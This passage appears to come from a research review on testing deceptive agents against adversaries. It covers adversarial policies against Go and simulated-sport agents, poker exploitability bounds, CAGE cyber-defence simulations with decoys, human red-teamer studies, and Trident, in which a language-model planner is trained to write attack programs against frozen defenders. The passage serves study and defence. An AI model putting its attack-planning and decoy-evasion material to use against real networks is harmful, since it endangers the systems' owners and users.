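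If the trained adversaries are σ₁ to σₙ, the result is a lower bound on exploitability:

exploitability(π) ≥ V − min over k of u(π, σₖ)

If the curve is still climbing at the largest training budget, the true exploitability is probably well above the bound. A curve that levels off is more reassuring, especially if different algorithms reach the same height, but they may all have missed the same weakness.

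The amount of training an adversary needs to find a weakness helps show how urgent that weakness is. A weakness is more urgent if an adversary finds it within minutes than if the search takes longer than the deceiver's own training.

### Simulated sports and Go

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Policies*, ran this kind of test on the simulated athletes of Bansal and colleagues. The new opponents trained for less than 3% as many time steps as the athletes. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. The usual blocker stopped the runner 47% of the time. The new one stopped it 86% of the time, mostly by lying on the ground in odd positions.

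When the researchers hid the new blocker's position from the runner, the runner got past almost every time. The runner had been falling over because of what it saw, not because the new blocker was better at physically blocking it. The new opponents were more effective in games where the victim observed more details, and they had little success in sumo between four-legged ants.

The athletes had trained extensively against other learners but still lost to behaviour that no sensible opponent would try. Bui and colleagues later used a better search to train opponents against frozen players in the same four games. These opponents exposed more weaknesses, winning or tying significantly more often than those from earlier methods.

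Bui and colleagues also retrained the players against the new opponents. The players became substantially more resistant to opponents produced by several methods. However, existing opponents are a limited test of a retrained player, because a new adversary can train against that player.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained adversaries against a frozen copy of KataGo, one of the strongest programs for the board game Go. The adversaries won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. They won by drawing it into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The same approach worked against other strong programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

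In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences: training on positions like those that had caused the blunders, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Some of these stopped the original adversaries, but newly trained adversaries beat all three, winning roughly 80% to 90% of games in the main tests. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the old one. A deceiver repaired after a test against adversaries trained to beat it would therefore need retesting against newly trained ones.

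### A bound without training

In poker, researchers can, without training an adversary, find a lower bound on how much a perfect opponent would win from a frozen program. Lisý and Bowling used one such method, local best response, to study poker programs from the 2016 competition. The method works out which hands the program might hold given its betting so far, then picks the action that would earn the most if the program's opponent never bet again in that hand. This play is short-sighted, so a perfect opponent would win at least as much.

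Even so, it won an average of more than three big blinds per hand from leading programs of the time. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. A player who folds every hand loses only 0.75 big blinds per hand on average, half a big blind in one position and a whole one in the other. The programs had done well against one another, so their tournament results had not revealed this weakness.

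The same method won nothing from DeepStack, a 2017 program that recalculates its strategy during play. This is some evidence of DeepStack's strength, but another method might find a weakness.

### Exploiting a known opponent safely

A researcher might conclude that a deceiver should always play an equilibrium policy. But that wastes an opportunity if the real adversary probably does follow a simple script. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, proposed a compromise called a restricted Nash response. It assumes that the opponent follows a known script with probability q and is otherwise free to play whatever hurts most. The deceiver then chooses the policy π that maximises

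q × u(π, script) + (1 − q) × (min over σ of u(π, σ))

In rock-paper-scissors, with "always rock" as the script, the solutions are simple.

| Probability that the opponent follows the script (q) | Policy | Average payoff against always rock | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Uniform random | 0 | 0 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Two-thirds paper, one-third rock | +0.67 | 0.33 |
| Above 2/3 | Always paper | +1 | 1 |

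The policy in the middle row gets two-thirds of the possible winnings with a third of the risk. Other compromises can win less than a policy that is equally exploitable. Playing paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each wins 0.25 per round against an opponent that always plays rock, and has an exploitability of 0.25. Playing paper 7/12 of the time, rock 4/12 and scissors 1/12 has the same exploitability but wins 0.5 per round against that opponent.

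In a two-player version of Texas hold'em, Johanson and colleagues found that restricted Nash responses were substantially more robust than ordinary best responses while still exploiting a suspected habit. The designer still has to choose q, however, and one who is wrongly certain that the adversary follows the script will end up with "always paper".

### Applying the tests to the landmark task

The team that Ghiya and Sycara trained could take all three tests without further training of its own. If it played the version with three landmarks and each adversary chose one at the end, a blind guess would find the target 33% of the time. At that rate, the 30 episodes that Ghiya and Sycara used would give a standard error of about 9 percentage points, and 300 episodes would give one under 3.

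Held-out adversaries could include one that goes to the landmark whose nearest agent is farthest away and one that goes to the landmark the team reached last. An adapting adversary could count how often each rule would have found the target in earlier episodes and follow the most successful one. It would have to be told the true target after each episode, and the target would have to change at random. Adversaries trained after the team's policy is finished would see the team's movements and earn a reward for reaching the target.

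Two comparison teams would make the results easier to interpret. One would go straight to the target, so any competent adversary should find the target. The other would train only to cover the landmarks, with no reward for deception.

| Test | Outcome | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out rules | Every rule finds the target about a third of the time | The team's movements confuse more than the training rule, though an untried rule might still work |
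| Held-out rules | The closest-agent rule rarely finds the target, but another rule often does | The team has learned to beat one rule and reveals the target to others |
| Adapting adversary | Its success stays near a third for hundreds of episodes | The team shows no pattern that this adversary can pick up |
| Adapting adversary | Its success starts low and climbs well above a third | The deception is useful for a few encounters, and the curve shows how many |
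| Trained afterwards | At least one adversary finds the target far more than a third of the time | The team's movements give the target away, and the best success rate is a lower bound on how much |
| Trained afterwards | Success is still rising when training stops | The adversaries need more training before anyone can judge the team |
| Trained afterwards | All the adversaries level off near a third, but easily find the target of the team that goes straight there | This is the strongest evidence of the three tests that the team hides its target well |
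| Trained afterwards | The adversaries fail even against the team that goes straight to the target | The adversaries learned badly, so the result says nothing about deception |

For example, the constructed team stays away from the target two times in three and from a decoy otherwise. An adversary that starts with the closest-agent rule and tallies the hits of both rules should raise its hit rate from about 17% to about 67% as it switches to the reversed rule. A well-trained adversary should also reach 67%, the Bayes hit rate for that team.

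A team policy that fails the harder tests is not always a mistake. In the restricted Nash calculation with the same constructed figures, the team does better to stand off the target every time if the chance that the adversary follows the closest-agent rule is above two-thirds, and to stand off each landmark equally often if it is below.

The team trained only for coverage might also keep every adversary near a third. If it matched the deceptive team on all three tests, the deception reward would have reduced coverage with no benefit.

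## Network-defence simulations: the same defender against different attackers

In simulated network defence, researchers have run the same finished defender against several different attackers, a comparison missing from the landmark experiment. The defender can set up decoy services, which look real and waste an intruder's effort, but it also inspects machines, removes intruders and restores machines to a clean state. One score covers all of these tasks, so a worse score against a new attacker doesn't necessarily mean that the decoys stopped fooling attackers.

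### The CAGE challenges

Most of this work uses the CAGE challenges, public competitions to build an automatic defender for a simulated network. *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) describes the second challenge, CAGE 2. Its network contains user machines, office servers and one critical operational server. Each turn, the attacker takes an action, such as scanning a machine or breaking into it, and the defender takes an action, such as setting up one of seven kinds of decoy. The defender loses points according to how much access the attacker has gained, and also whenever it restores a machine, so a perfect score is zero.

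The two main attackers are scripts. B-line starts with full knowledge of the network and follows an almost fixed path through it. Meander has to discover the network as it goes, and takes over each part before moving on to the next. The team that won the first CAGE challenge used opponent modelling limited to these two scripts. It trained one policy against each and a third to choose between them, and a version of the same design won CAGE 2.

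CAGE 4 has a larger network, divided among five defending agents. Each episode lasts 500 steps, and the number of machines and the services they run change from one episode to the next. The defenders lose points when simulated users can't work or reach a service, and when the attacker completes a disruptive action.

The standard attacker in CAGE 4 is a finite-state script. It records each machine's state, from discovered to fully controlled, and chooses its next action at random, using fixed probabilities for that state. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) lists these probabilities. After scanning a machine, the attacker checks it for decoys 25% of the time, and when it tries to break in, it avoids any decoys it has found. The 25% chance stays the same however many decoys the attacker has already run into.

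### A weaker attacker that did better

Wolk and colleagues came second in CAGE 2 and then tested their six learned defenders against RandomMeander, a new version of the Meander attacker that the defenders had never faced. The original Meander returns to a machine it has already broken into only if its latest attempt there failed, so it usually leaves a machine alone once the defender has cleaned it. RandomMeander can attack any machine it knows about, so it can retake machines it has lost, but it also wastes turns attacking machines it already controls.

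The table shows average scores over 1,000 games of 100 steps. PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Defender | Against Meander | Against RandomMeander |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −972.4 | −794.0 |
| Acts at random | −566.4 | −428.2 |
| Hand-written rule that restores machines | −192.6 | −175.2 |
| Hierarchical PPO | −57.9 | −42.1 |
| PPO with a learned representation of actions | −24.3 | −27.0 |
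| Tuned PPO | −22.8 | −37.5 |
| Ensemble of PPO policies | −19.8 | −26.3 |
| Ensemble of ensembles | −19.5 | −26.8 |
| PPO trained on a sequence of settings | −18.2 | −24.7 |

The first three defenders never trained against Meander, and all three did better against RandomMeander than against Meander. RandomMeander is therefore the weaker attacker, yet five of the six learned defenders did worse against it. The most likely explanation is that they had learned habits suited to Meander in particular. Wolk and colleagues point out that the defenders had never seen an attacker retake a lost machine. The exception, hierarchical PPO, had the worst score of the six against Meander, and Wolk and colleagues suggest that it was less closely tuned to each attacker's behaviour.

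The drops are small in absolute terms, between about 3 and 15 points, and every learned defender still did far better than the restoring rule. Scores also varied a good deal with the random seed, so the smallest drop may be noise. The experiment is valuable because it includes untrained defenders, which make it possible to tell whether a worse score came from the learned defenders' habits or from a more damaging attacker.

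### Graph-based defenders

Learned defenders can also depend too closely on the network they defend. The defenders in CAGE 2 received a fixed list of facts in which each position referred to a particular machine. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (King, Bowman and Huang, 2025) reports that changing only the order of the machines can make such a defender no better than random.

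King and colleagues instead represent the network as a graph, with machines as nodes and communication between them as edges. The defender uses the same calculation for every node, scoring each possible action from the features of that machine and its neighbours. A new machine adds another node and another set of actions, so the defender doesn't need retraining. The researchers report that their defenders did better than all earlier ones when the network changed or new attackers appeared in the more complex environments.

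The CAGE 4 defender KEEP finished fifth in the competition. It has become one of two standard reference defenders because its code and trained policy are public. The other is H-MARL Expert, a hierarchical defender that divides the job into smaller tasks and uses a hand-written rule to choose between them.

### Two more damaging attackers

In *Trident*, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) object that researchers have tested learned defenders almost exclusively against fixed scripts. They cite a review, *SoK: The Pitfalls of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cybersecurity* (McFadden and co-authors, 2026), which identifies the fixed attacker as one of the field's most common pitfalls. Rice and colleagues examined five published tables of CAGE 4 results and found that three of them rank defenders, and that all three use only the standard attacker.

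Trident trains a language model to plan attacks on a frozen defender. One model summarises logs of earlier attacks, a second (the planner) proposes a strategy, and a third turns the strategy into a program that plays a whole episode against the defender. Only the planner learns. It produces eight strategies at a time, and training makes it more likely to repeat the ones that scored above the group's average. Masukawa and colleagues trained a separate planner against each defender.

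In the terms used for earlier experiments, this is an adversary trained afterwards. The program can react to events during an episode, but it doesn't learn from them.

Rice and colleagues wrote a new attacker that doesn't learn, and they chose its settings by hand. The attacker keeps the standard attacker's states and actions but moves faster towards full control of a machine, spends more of its time on disruptive actions, and returns more often to machines it already controls.

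The table compares the attackers in the two studies. The two rows for the standard attacker give each study's own measurement.

| Attacker | Study | Graph-based defender | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard script | Masukawa and colleagues | −202 | −133 |
| Standard script | Rice and colleagues | −187 | −136 |
| Attacker trained with PPO | Masukawa and colleagues | −311 | −272 |
| Programs from the planner before training | Masukawa and colleagues | −499 | −598 |
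| Rewritten script, no learning | Rice and colleagues | −1,116 | −843 |
| Programs from the trained planner | Masukawa and colleagues | −2,084 | −850 |

The hierarchical defender appears to be the same in both studies. Masukawa and colleagues write that they used the published version, and Rice and colleagues found that the copy in Trident's code repository is byte-for-byte identical to it. The graph-based defenders share a basic design but are different trained policies. Rice and colleagues used the released KEEP, while Masukawa and colleagues trained their own. The trained policy in their repository has a larger network than their paper describes, and it is unclear from the repository whether that policy produced the published scores.

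The test procedures also differ. Masukawa and colleagues averaged three runs of 500 episodes each, while Rice and colleagues used 100 episodes. Both used 500-step episodes, and their scores for the hierarchical defender against the standard attacker are within 4 points of each other, so the comparison is reasonably sound for that defender but much less reliable for the graph-based one.

### Changed goals or learning

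The rewritten script did about as much damage to the hierarchical defender as the trained planner did. The defender lost 706 more points against the script, and 717 more against the planner, than against the standard attacker in the same study. The graph-based defenders lost 928 more points against the script and 1,881 more against the planner, so the script caused about half as much extra damage.

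Replacing the standard attacker with Trident's planner changes the attacker's goal as well as adding learning, so much of the damage that seems to result from learning may come from the new goal. The standard attacker isn't written to minimise the defender's score. Even with full control of a machine, it may spend half its moves looking for others. Trident's planner earns reward for gaining control of machines and disrupting them, and in CAGE 4 that reward had a correlation of between −0.87 and −0.94 with the defender's score.

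The other rows of the table show that the planner's language model did considerable damage even before it was trained against the defenders. Its programs caused about 65% of the extra damage that the trained version caused against the hierarchical defender, and about 16% against the graph-based defender. These figures slightly overstate the untrained model's damage, because Masukawa and colleagues left out its programs that crashed.

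The PPO attacker shows that learning doesn't guarantee a strong attacker. It trained against each frozen defender for 4 million steps, more than three times the planner's 1.2 million, but did much less damage than the rewritten script. Against another hierarchical defender, it did a third as much damage as the standard script (a score of −315 instead of −941).

Rice and colleagues also tested versions of their script between the standard and full ones. They first changed only the probabilities of the script's actions, then made it increasingly likely to return to a machine it already fully controlled.

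| Script | KEEP's score |
|---|---|
| Standard | −187 |
| New action probabilities only | −317 |
| Also gives 4% of its choice of machine to those it fully controls | −325 |
| 16% | −539 |
| 32% | −773 |
| 48% | −928 |
| 64%, the full script | −1,116 |

The new action probabilities account for 129 points of the total fall, or about 14%, and the preference for machines the attacker already controls accounts for the rest. The split might differ if the changes came in the other order, because each change may make the other more damaging.

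Rice and colleagues ran KEEP against eight more hand-written attackers from Trident, and seven did less damage than the standard one. Six of those seven concentrate on one part of the network, and KEEP scored between −99 and −127 against them. Two of the eight change their behaviour during an episode in response to their own failures. KEEP scored −166 against one and −206 against the other, so adapting in this way made little difference.

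The rewritten script isn't fully independent evidence of how easily someone could have written such an attacker. It uses the format Trident provides for its planner, which lets an attacker change its action probabilities and its preferences among machines. An example program in the Trident paper already gives extra weight to machines the attacker controls. The planner's training may therefore have helped show which changes were worth trying, even though nobody trained the script.

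An attacker could do more damage to the hierarchical defender than the two similar scores indicate. In a variant of Trident that gave the program-writing model no chance to repair its mistakes, one of three training runs brought the defender's score down to −1,358, while the other two reached only −646 and −741.

### Whether the defenders' habits were to blame

A more damaging attacker can lower a defender's score without exploiting anything the defender has learned. In CAGE 2, the untrained defenders made it possible to distinguish this effect from exploitation. Neither CAGE 4 study reports how an untrained defender's score changes between the standard attacker and the stronger ones, so the sixfold losses could reflect exploited weaknesses in what the defenders had learned, a more damaging attacker, or both.

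Rice and colleagues wrote a defender that can see which machines the attacker controls and restores them. It scored −275 against the rewritten script, so a defender with perfect information could avoid most of KEEP's loss. KEEP sees only alerts, however, and some of its loss may be unavoidable for any defender with that limitation.

They also continued training KEEP against the rewritten script, in three separate runs. The average gains were about 26, 72 and 109 points, small compared with the fall of 928. If the fall came mainly from habits that suited the standard attacker, practice against the new one might have been expected to recover more of it. Longer or better training might still do so, since the same audit found several faults in KEEP's training program.

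A fairer comparison would run a hand-written attacker and a trained one, both with the same goal, against the same frozen defender. The difference in their results would show what learning adds. Running a few untrained defenders against the standard attacker and the hand-written one would show how much of the remaining fall comes from the attacker's new goal alone. For KEEP, running Trident's finished programs against the released policy would be a useful start.

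### Scores that change when the defence doesn't

Part of the CAGE 4 score has little to do with how well the defender protects the network. The simulator deducts a point every time a defender requests a machine restore, a penalty missing from the reward tables in the challenge's instructions. Rice and colleagues found that this penalty makes up 41% of KEEP's loss against the standard attacker. It also accounts for 40 of the 51 points between KEEP and the hierarchical defender.

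The simulator deducts the point even when it ignores the order. Restoring a machine takes five steps, and the simulator ignores any new order to an agent that is still busy. Both reference defenders check whether an agent is busy before giving it an order. When Rice and colleagues switched off this check in the hierarchical defender, its score fell from −136 to −282, although the simulator carried out the same actions as before in all 100 episodes. This drop was slightly larger than the one caused by the PPO attacker.

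Randomness also makes small score differences hard to interpret. KEEP chooses its actions probabilistically, but the official test program fixes the random seed for the simulated network and not for these choices. Rice and colleagues attribute about 89% of the variation between KEEP's episodes to its random choices. KEEP's average score over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6 points against the standard attacker and 32 against the rewritten one. Two runs of the same policy differed by as much as 15 points, whereas the top two competition entries were less than 5 points apart.

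The same policy scored −552 instead of −187 when it always took its most probable action. Scores also varied between training runs. Rice and colleagues trained KEEP from scratch with three seeds, and it scored −317, −219 and −190 against the standard attacker.

None of this explains the large drops against the stronger attackers. The penalty for restoring machines accounts for only 7% of KEEP's loss against the rewritten script and 5% of the hierarchical defender's, and the drops are many times the standard error. But showing that better decoys improve the score by 10 or 20 points would require several seeds and a separate count of restore requests.

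### What the decoys contributed

The rewritten script did about six times as much damage as the standard attacker, even though it checks for decoys less often. After scanning a machine, it checks 10% or 20% of the time, depending on what it knows about that part of the network, compared with 25% for the standard attacker.

Trident's evidence that an attacker learned to avoid decoys comes from a different simulator, CyberWheel, in which a single defender protects 15 machines. Under CyberWheel's default rewards, the attacker earns reward for disrupting a decoy, and the defender earns reward for misleading the attacker. When Masukawa and colleagues trained the planner with these rewards, it attacked decoys repeatedly and both sides' rewards rose. After they added a penalty for touching decoys, the planner learned to write programs that abandoned a machine after several failures.

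The defender's average reward fell from 4,575 against the standard attacker to 36 against the trained planner and −66 against a PPO attacker. The defender earns much of its reward by misleading the attacker, so the drop suggests that the decoys stopped working, but it could also occur if the attacker did almost nothing. Counting the real servers each attacker disrupted would show whether it got past the decoys or stopped attacking.

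The earlier *Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense* (Walter, Ferguson-Walter and Ridley, 2021) added honeypots and other decoys to CyberBattleSim, Microsoft's network simulator, but did not treat the defender as a learner. In its experiments, the progress of attackers based on reinforcement learning depended on how many decoys there were and where they were. This is more direct evidence than any overall CAGE score that decoys can hinder a learning attacker.

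Decoys may have contributed to the CAGE 2 defenders' scores. When Wolk and colleagues swapped the operating systems of two servers but left the attackers' routes unchanged, all six defenders' losses rose, by between 89% and 213%. The researchers think this is probably because each decoy works only on a particular operating system, so the decoys the defenders had learned to use no longer suited the servers. But the swap also changed what the defenders observed, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

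Rice and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of decoys in CAGE 4. They compared hand-written defenders with and without decoys against their rewritten script, while a separate program supervised each defender and restored machines that the attacker had really taken. In an early version of the test, a defender with decoys scored 244 points worse than a similar one without them, partly because setting up decoys kept its agents busy and the simulator dropped more of the supervisor's commands. When the supervisor waited until agents were free, the gap shrank to 41 points.

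The closest comparison in that study is between two defenders that follow the same rule, except that one also uses its spare steps to put a decoy on every server. The defender with decoys scored 8 points worse than the one without, with a 95% interval from 29 points worse to 13 points better, so the test detected no benefit or harm. Decoys may have added little because the supervisor could already see which machines the attacker controlled. The result also covers only hand-written defenders and an attacker that seldom checks for decoys. It doesn't show how much KEEP or the hierarchical defender gains from its own decoys, or whether a trained attacker or a person would learn to recognise them.

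## Experiments with people as the adversary

A person may become suspicious, look for the deception, or give up, unlike the standard attacker in the network simulations. Experiments with people therefore test assumptions built into scripted attackers.

### The Tularosa study

The Tularosa study placed more than 130 professional red teamers, security specialists who attack networks to find their weaknesses, in a simulated company network for two days. In *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) analysed the first day's results for 123 of them. Each participant worked alone on a copy of the same network, which had 50 real machines. For about half the participants, it also had 50 decoys. These answered scans much as real machines do, but every attempt to break into one failed. Some participants in each half read beforehand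 that there might be deception on the network.

| | No decoys, uninformed | No decoys, informed | Decoys, uninformed | Decoys, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Average alerts for EternalBlue attacks on real machines | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
| Average number of successful exploits reported | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Participants known to have taken valuable files | 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

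EternalBlue is a well-known attack on Windows file sharing, and the researchers left several machines open to it.

The decoys hindered the attackers at most stages. With decoys present, 52% of the commands that contained a machine's address were aimed at a decoy. Half the machines were decoys, so this is about the share expected from attackers who couldn't tell decoys from real machines. EternalBlue attacks on real machines also fell by about half. A script that chose its targets at random would have wasted just as much effort, so a failure to recognise decoys could explain both figures without any other psychological effect.

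But the number of successes participants reported fell by more than two-thirds, so the decoys may have hindered them beyond absorbing some of their attempts. Uninformed participants with decoys got nearly three times as many EternalBlue failure messages as any other group, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think these participants kept retrying because they blamed themselves or their tools.

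Decoys also gave early warning. Every participant who attacked a network with decoys set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful break-in on a real machine.

*The Moonraker Study*, by Shade, Rogers and colleagues, found a similar effect with a different kind of deception, which intercepted attackers' commands on a machine and returned false output. The participants were computer specialists who didn't know about the deception. Fewer of them completed the task when the deception was present, and those who did took longer.

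### Deception that the target knows about

In the Tularosa study, participants who were told about deception touched their first decoy after about 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for those who weren't told. They also aimed a popular attack tool at an average of 3.4 decoys, compared with 1.7. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues conclude that telling people about deception led them to look for it, and one participant wrote that they had wasted a lot of time doing so.

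Only 11 informed participants tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 uninformed ones. The researchers interpret this as another sign of slower progress. It could also mean that the informed participants had become better at avoiding decoys, which is what a defender would fear.

The effect on the real machines matters more, and the evidence that the notice helped protect them is mixed. Informed participants with decoys made far fewer EternalBlue attacks on real machines than uninformed ones, but they reported almost as many successful exploits, and their screens showed slightly more EternalBlue success messages (107, against 93). The significant differences in attacks on real machines are between the informed group with decoys and the group with neither decoys nor notice, so that comparison changes both the decoys and the notice at once. The study is therefore good evidence that a vague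 notice doesn't defeat decoys, but weaker evidence that it makes them work better. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues expect decoys to be less effective against attackers who know which product is in use and how the defender has set it up.

The notice had no statistically significant effect on progress when there were no decoys, but it did change how some people explained their failures. One participant wrote, "This network was filled with deception", although it contained none.

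*An Empirical Assessment of the Effectiveness of Deception for Cyber Defense* (Ferguson-Walter, 2020) describes an earlier pilot study on a working network. A team that expected deception decided that a real machine was fake, partly because the user's surname contained only consonants, and spent time trying to confirm this instead of stealing data. The Tularosa network had no real users and few of the oddities that might arouse such suspicion, which the researchers think may explain why the notice alone had so little effect.

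In *The Tularosa Study*, by Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, decoys made participants suspicious, but only one participant correctly identified any of them. Two raters scored participants' written answers from 1 (sure there was no deception) to 5 (sure there was). The average was 3.60 with decoys and 2.19 without. It was 3.21 with the notice and 2.58 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The participant who identified decoys also mistook several real machines for fakes and wrote, "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot."

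There is reason for some caution about the statistics in the 2021 analysis. Many of the p-values are between 0.01 and 0.05, and the paper omits non-significant comparisons to save space, so readers can't tell how many of the positive results to expect by chance. At least one p-value also looks wrong. For attempts to use a stolen administrator account, the paper gives a chi-squared value of 4.48 and a p-value of 0.0034, but that chi-squared value corresponds to a p-value of at least 0.034.

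In some ways, the setting was also easier for the defender than a real attack. Participants had one day on each network, although more than half said their usual jobs last a week or longer. They worked without teammates or proprietary tools, and they had little reason to be careful because getting caught had no consequences. Nobody knows how closely red teamers resemble criminals or spies. However, the decoys were basic, and better ones might have fooled people for longer.

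### Warnings designed for a perfectly rational attacker

In *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception* (2021), Cranford, Tambe and colleagues studied a much simpler decision. Online participants played an employee who steals data from the company's computers while two security analysts keep watch. On each turn, the player sees six computers, each with a reward, a penalty and the probability that an analyst is watching it. The player picks one, may get a warning that an analyst is watching it, and then attacks or withdraws. Withdrawing earns nothing, while an attack earns the reward if no analyst is watching and incurs the penalty otherwise.

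If an analyst is watching, the warning always appears. If not, a false warning appears with probability

(penalty × m / reward) / (1 − m)

where m is the probability that an analyst is watching.

Attacking one computer in the game wins 5 points if it is unwatched and loses 5 if it is watched, which happens 36% of the time. When nobody is watching, the formula gives a false warning 56% of the time. Overall, 36% of attempts bring a true warning, 36% a false one, and 28% none. An attack after a warning is therefore equally likely to win or lose, and averages zero points. If all warnings were true, the attacker could withdraw whenever one appeared and attack safely the other 64% of the time, for an average of 3.2 points. The false warnings reduce that average to 1.4.

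Like a player who bluffs with one Jack in three, the defender lies just often enough that the attacker gains nothing by ignoring the warning. The theory then assumes that an indifferent attacker will withdraw.

| Condition | Participants | Predicted attack rate | Actual attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 96 | 100% | 98.4% |
| True and false warnings | 98 | 33% | 79.4% |
| Same warnings, with the percentage of false ones shown | 96 | 33% | 81.1% |

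The warnings reduced attacks, but by much less than the theory predicts. Warnings appear on about two-thirds of turns on average. If people always attacked when they saw no warning, they must also have attacked roughly 70% of the time when they saw one.

This result doesn't show that the participants were irrational, because attacking after a warning and withdrawing both yield zero on average, so a rational player could do either. The predicted 33% depends entirely on how the theory breaks the tie. If the defender sent slightly fewer false warnings, attacking after a warning would lose on average, and the experiment would be a fairer test of whether people respond to the odds.

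Showing players how often each computer's warnings were false made no detectable difference. As in the Tularosa study, disclosing the deception did not ruin it, though here the deception was weaker to begin with. The experiment had no condition with only true warnings, so it can't show how much the false ones reduced credibility.

Players received $1 for taking part and two cents for each point, up to $4.50 more. A bad decision cost them at most 20 cents, whereas a real employee could lose a job or go to prison, so the 79% figure is probably weak evidence of how often real insiders would ignore such a warning.

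### A model that decides from memory

Cranford and colleagues compared the players with a model based on instance-based learning, a theory of how people make decisions from experience. The model stores each experience as a separate instance, which contains the situation (the reward, the penalty, the probability that an analyst is watching and whether there was a warning), the decision, and the points that followed.

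To estimate what an attack would earn, the model first gives each stored instance an activation:

activation = ln(Σ t^−0.5) − mismatch + noise

Here t is the time since each occurrence of the instance, so recent and frequent experiences count for more. The mismatch is larger the less the instance resembles the present situation. The noise makes retrieval partly random. The model then turns the activations into weights that add up to 1 and averages the stored outcomes:

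weight of instance i = exp(activation of i) / Σ exp(activation of each instance)

expected outcome = Σ (weight × stored outcome)

Suppose a simulated player has attacked twice after a warning, winning 5 points one turn ago and losing 6 points four turns ago. Ignoring noise and mismatch, the win has a weight of two-thirds and the loss one-third, so the expected outcome is 3.33 − 2 = +1.33 and the player attacks. If the order had been reversed, the expected outcome would have been 1.67 − 4 = −2.33 and the player would have withdrawn.

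The full model makes two decisions. It picks the computer with the highest expected outcome, then estimates the outcome again once it knows whether there is a warning. The warning hides the computer's details on the screen, so the second estimate depends only on whether there is a warning. The model also stores this estimate as a new instance before it learns the result. An optimistic estimate then becomes part of the evidence for the next one, which is one way the model can produce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

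This model's response to a given warning depends on what has happened to it so far, so two simulated players can end up with different habits. It therefore counts as an adversary that adapts during play, whereas a simple script would respond to the same warning in the same way every time.

The instance-based model also differs from a typical reinforcement learner. Q-learning updates a running estimate for each action in each situation after every reward, without keeping the individual experiences. The instance-based model stores the experiences and calculates values only when needed. It can start playing after a handful of experiences, whereas the deceivers and adversaries in co-training experiments need thousands of episodes or more. Cranford and colleagues started it with five simulated practice turns and two instances representing the instructions. They mostly used standard memory settings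 and did not train the model to maximize its score.

In each round, the model's predicted attack rates for the ordinary warnings typically differed from people's actual rates by 3 to 6 percentage points. When people were shown the percentage of false warnings, the difference was 10 to 15 points. The model treats that percentage as another feature of the situation, but people may have paid little attention to it.

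A defender can use such a model to choose its deception. Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Cyber Deception*, developed warnings that adjust to each individual. Cranford, Ou and colleagues (2023) later developed Confusion Signaling, which is meant to account for uncertainty in how people process information, and tested it on both people and simulated players. Both methods replace the perfectly rational attacker with a more realistic one, but they still depend on how well the model predicts the person.

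### People watching deceptive routes

Liu and colleagues introduced the ambiguity model for hiding a destination and tested it on 69 online participants. Each participant saw 38 routes, cut off after 25%, 50% or 75% of the journey, and estimated where the agent was going. The maps had three or five possible destinations. Some routes came from an honest agent, some from the ambiguity model, and some from agents that deliberately mixed in irrational moves. The instructions explained that the agent might be hiding its destination.

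After a quarter of the route, people did little better than chance, even with the honest agent. On average they judged it deceptive at that stage, though the naive observer algorithm never did. The researchers suspect that people expected a feint and so doubted the obvious destination. A warning about deception can therefore make an observer worse at reading honest behaviour.

The deceptive routes still misled people after 75% of the journey, by which point the algorithm had generally identified the real destination. But people were slower to interpret any route, so some of this apparent success may reflect the difficulty of the task. With three destinations, participants were slightly more accurate at 75% about the ambiguity model's routes than about the honest agent's. The difference was less than 3 percentage points, and Liu and colleagues attribute it to noise. Deception worked better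 with five destinations.

Participants were paid a flat $4, so they had little reason to try hard. They spent about 11.5 minutes on all 38 judgements, or 18 seconds each, which left little time to study the routes. Liu and colleagues also don't mention telling participants whether their guesses were right. The observers therefore suspected deception but had no good way to learn the agent's habits, unlike the neural-network observer, which learned to see through the same model's deception over 400 trips.

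### Whether the effect fades with experience

The second day of the Tularosa study cannot show whether people get better at dealing with deception, because no group met decoys on both days. The group that began with neither decoys nor notice got decoys on the second day, and the other three groups worked without decoys or notice. This design can show whether the effects of deception last after it ends.

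In her dissertation, Ferguson-Walter reports that frustration rose from the first day to the second in the group that gained decoys and fell in the other three. She attributes the fall to both practice and the absence of decoys. She leaves a full analysis of any lasting effects on behaviour to later work.

The signalling game comes closer, because each player made 100 decisions under the same kind of warning and saw the result of every attack. But the overall attack rate of 79% doesn't show whether players attacked at a steady rate or attacked more often as they came to distrust the warnings.

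In theory, the false warnings should stay effective for longer than the decoys. The warnings come at a rate that makes attacking and withdrawing equally good, so a player who learns that rate exactly still can't gain by ignoring them. The decoys in the Tularosa study had a detectable pattern, because every attack on them failed, and an attacker with weeks instead of a day might learn to recognise it. In *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data*, Major, Souza and colleagues (2021) expect attackers to learn what kinds of deception a fixed set of rules produces and then avoid them, and argue that defenders will have to keep changing their deception in response.

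## Deception games between language-model agents

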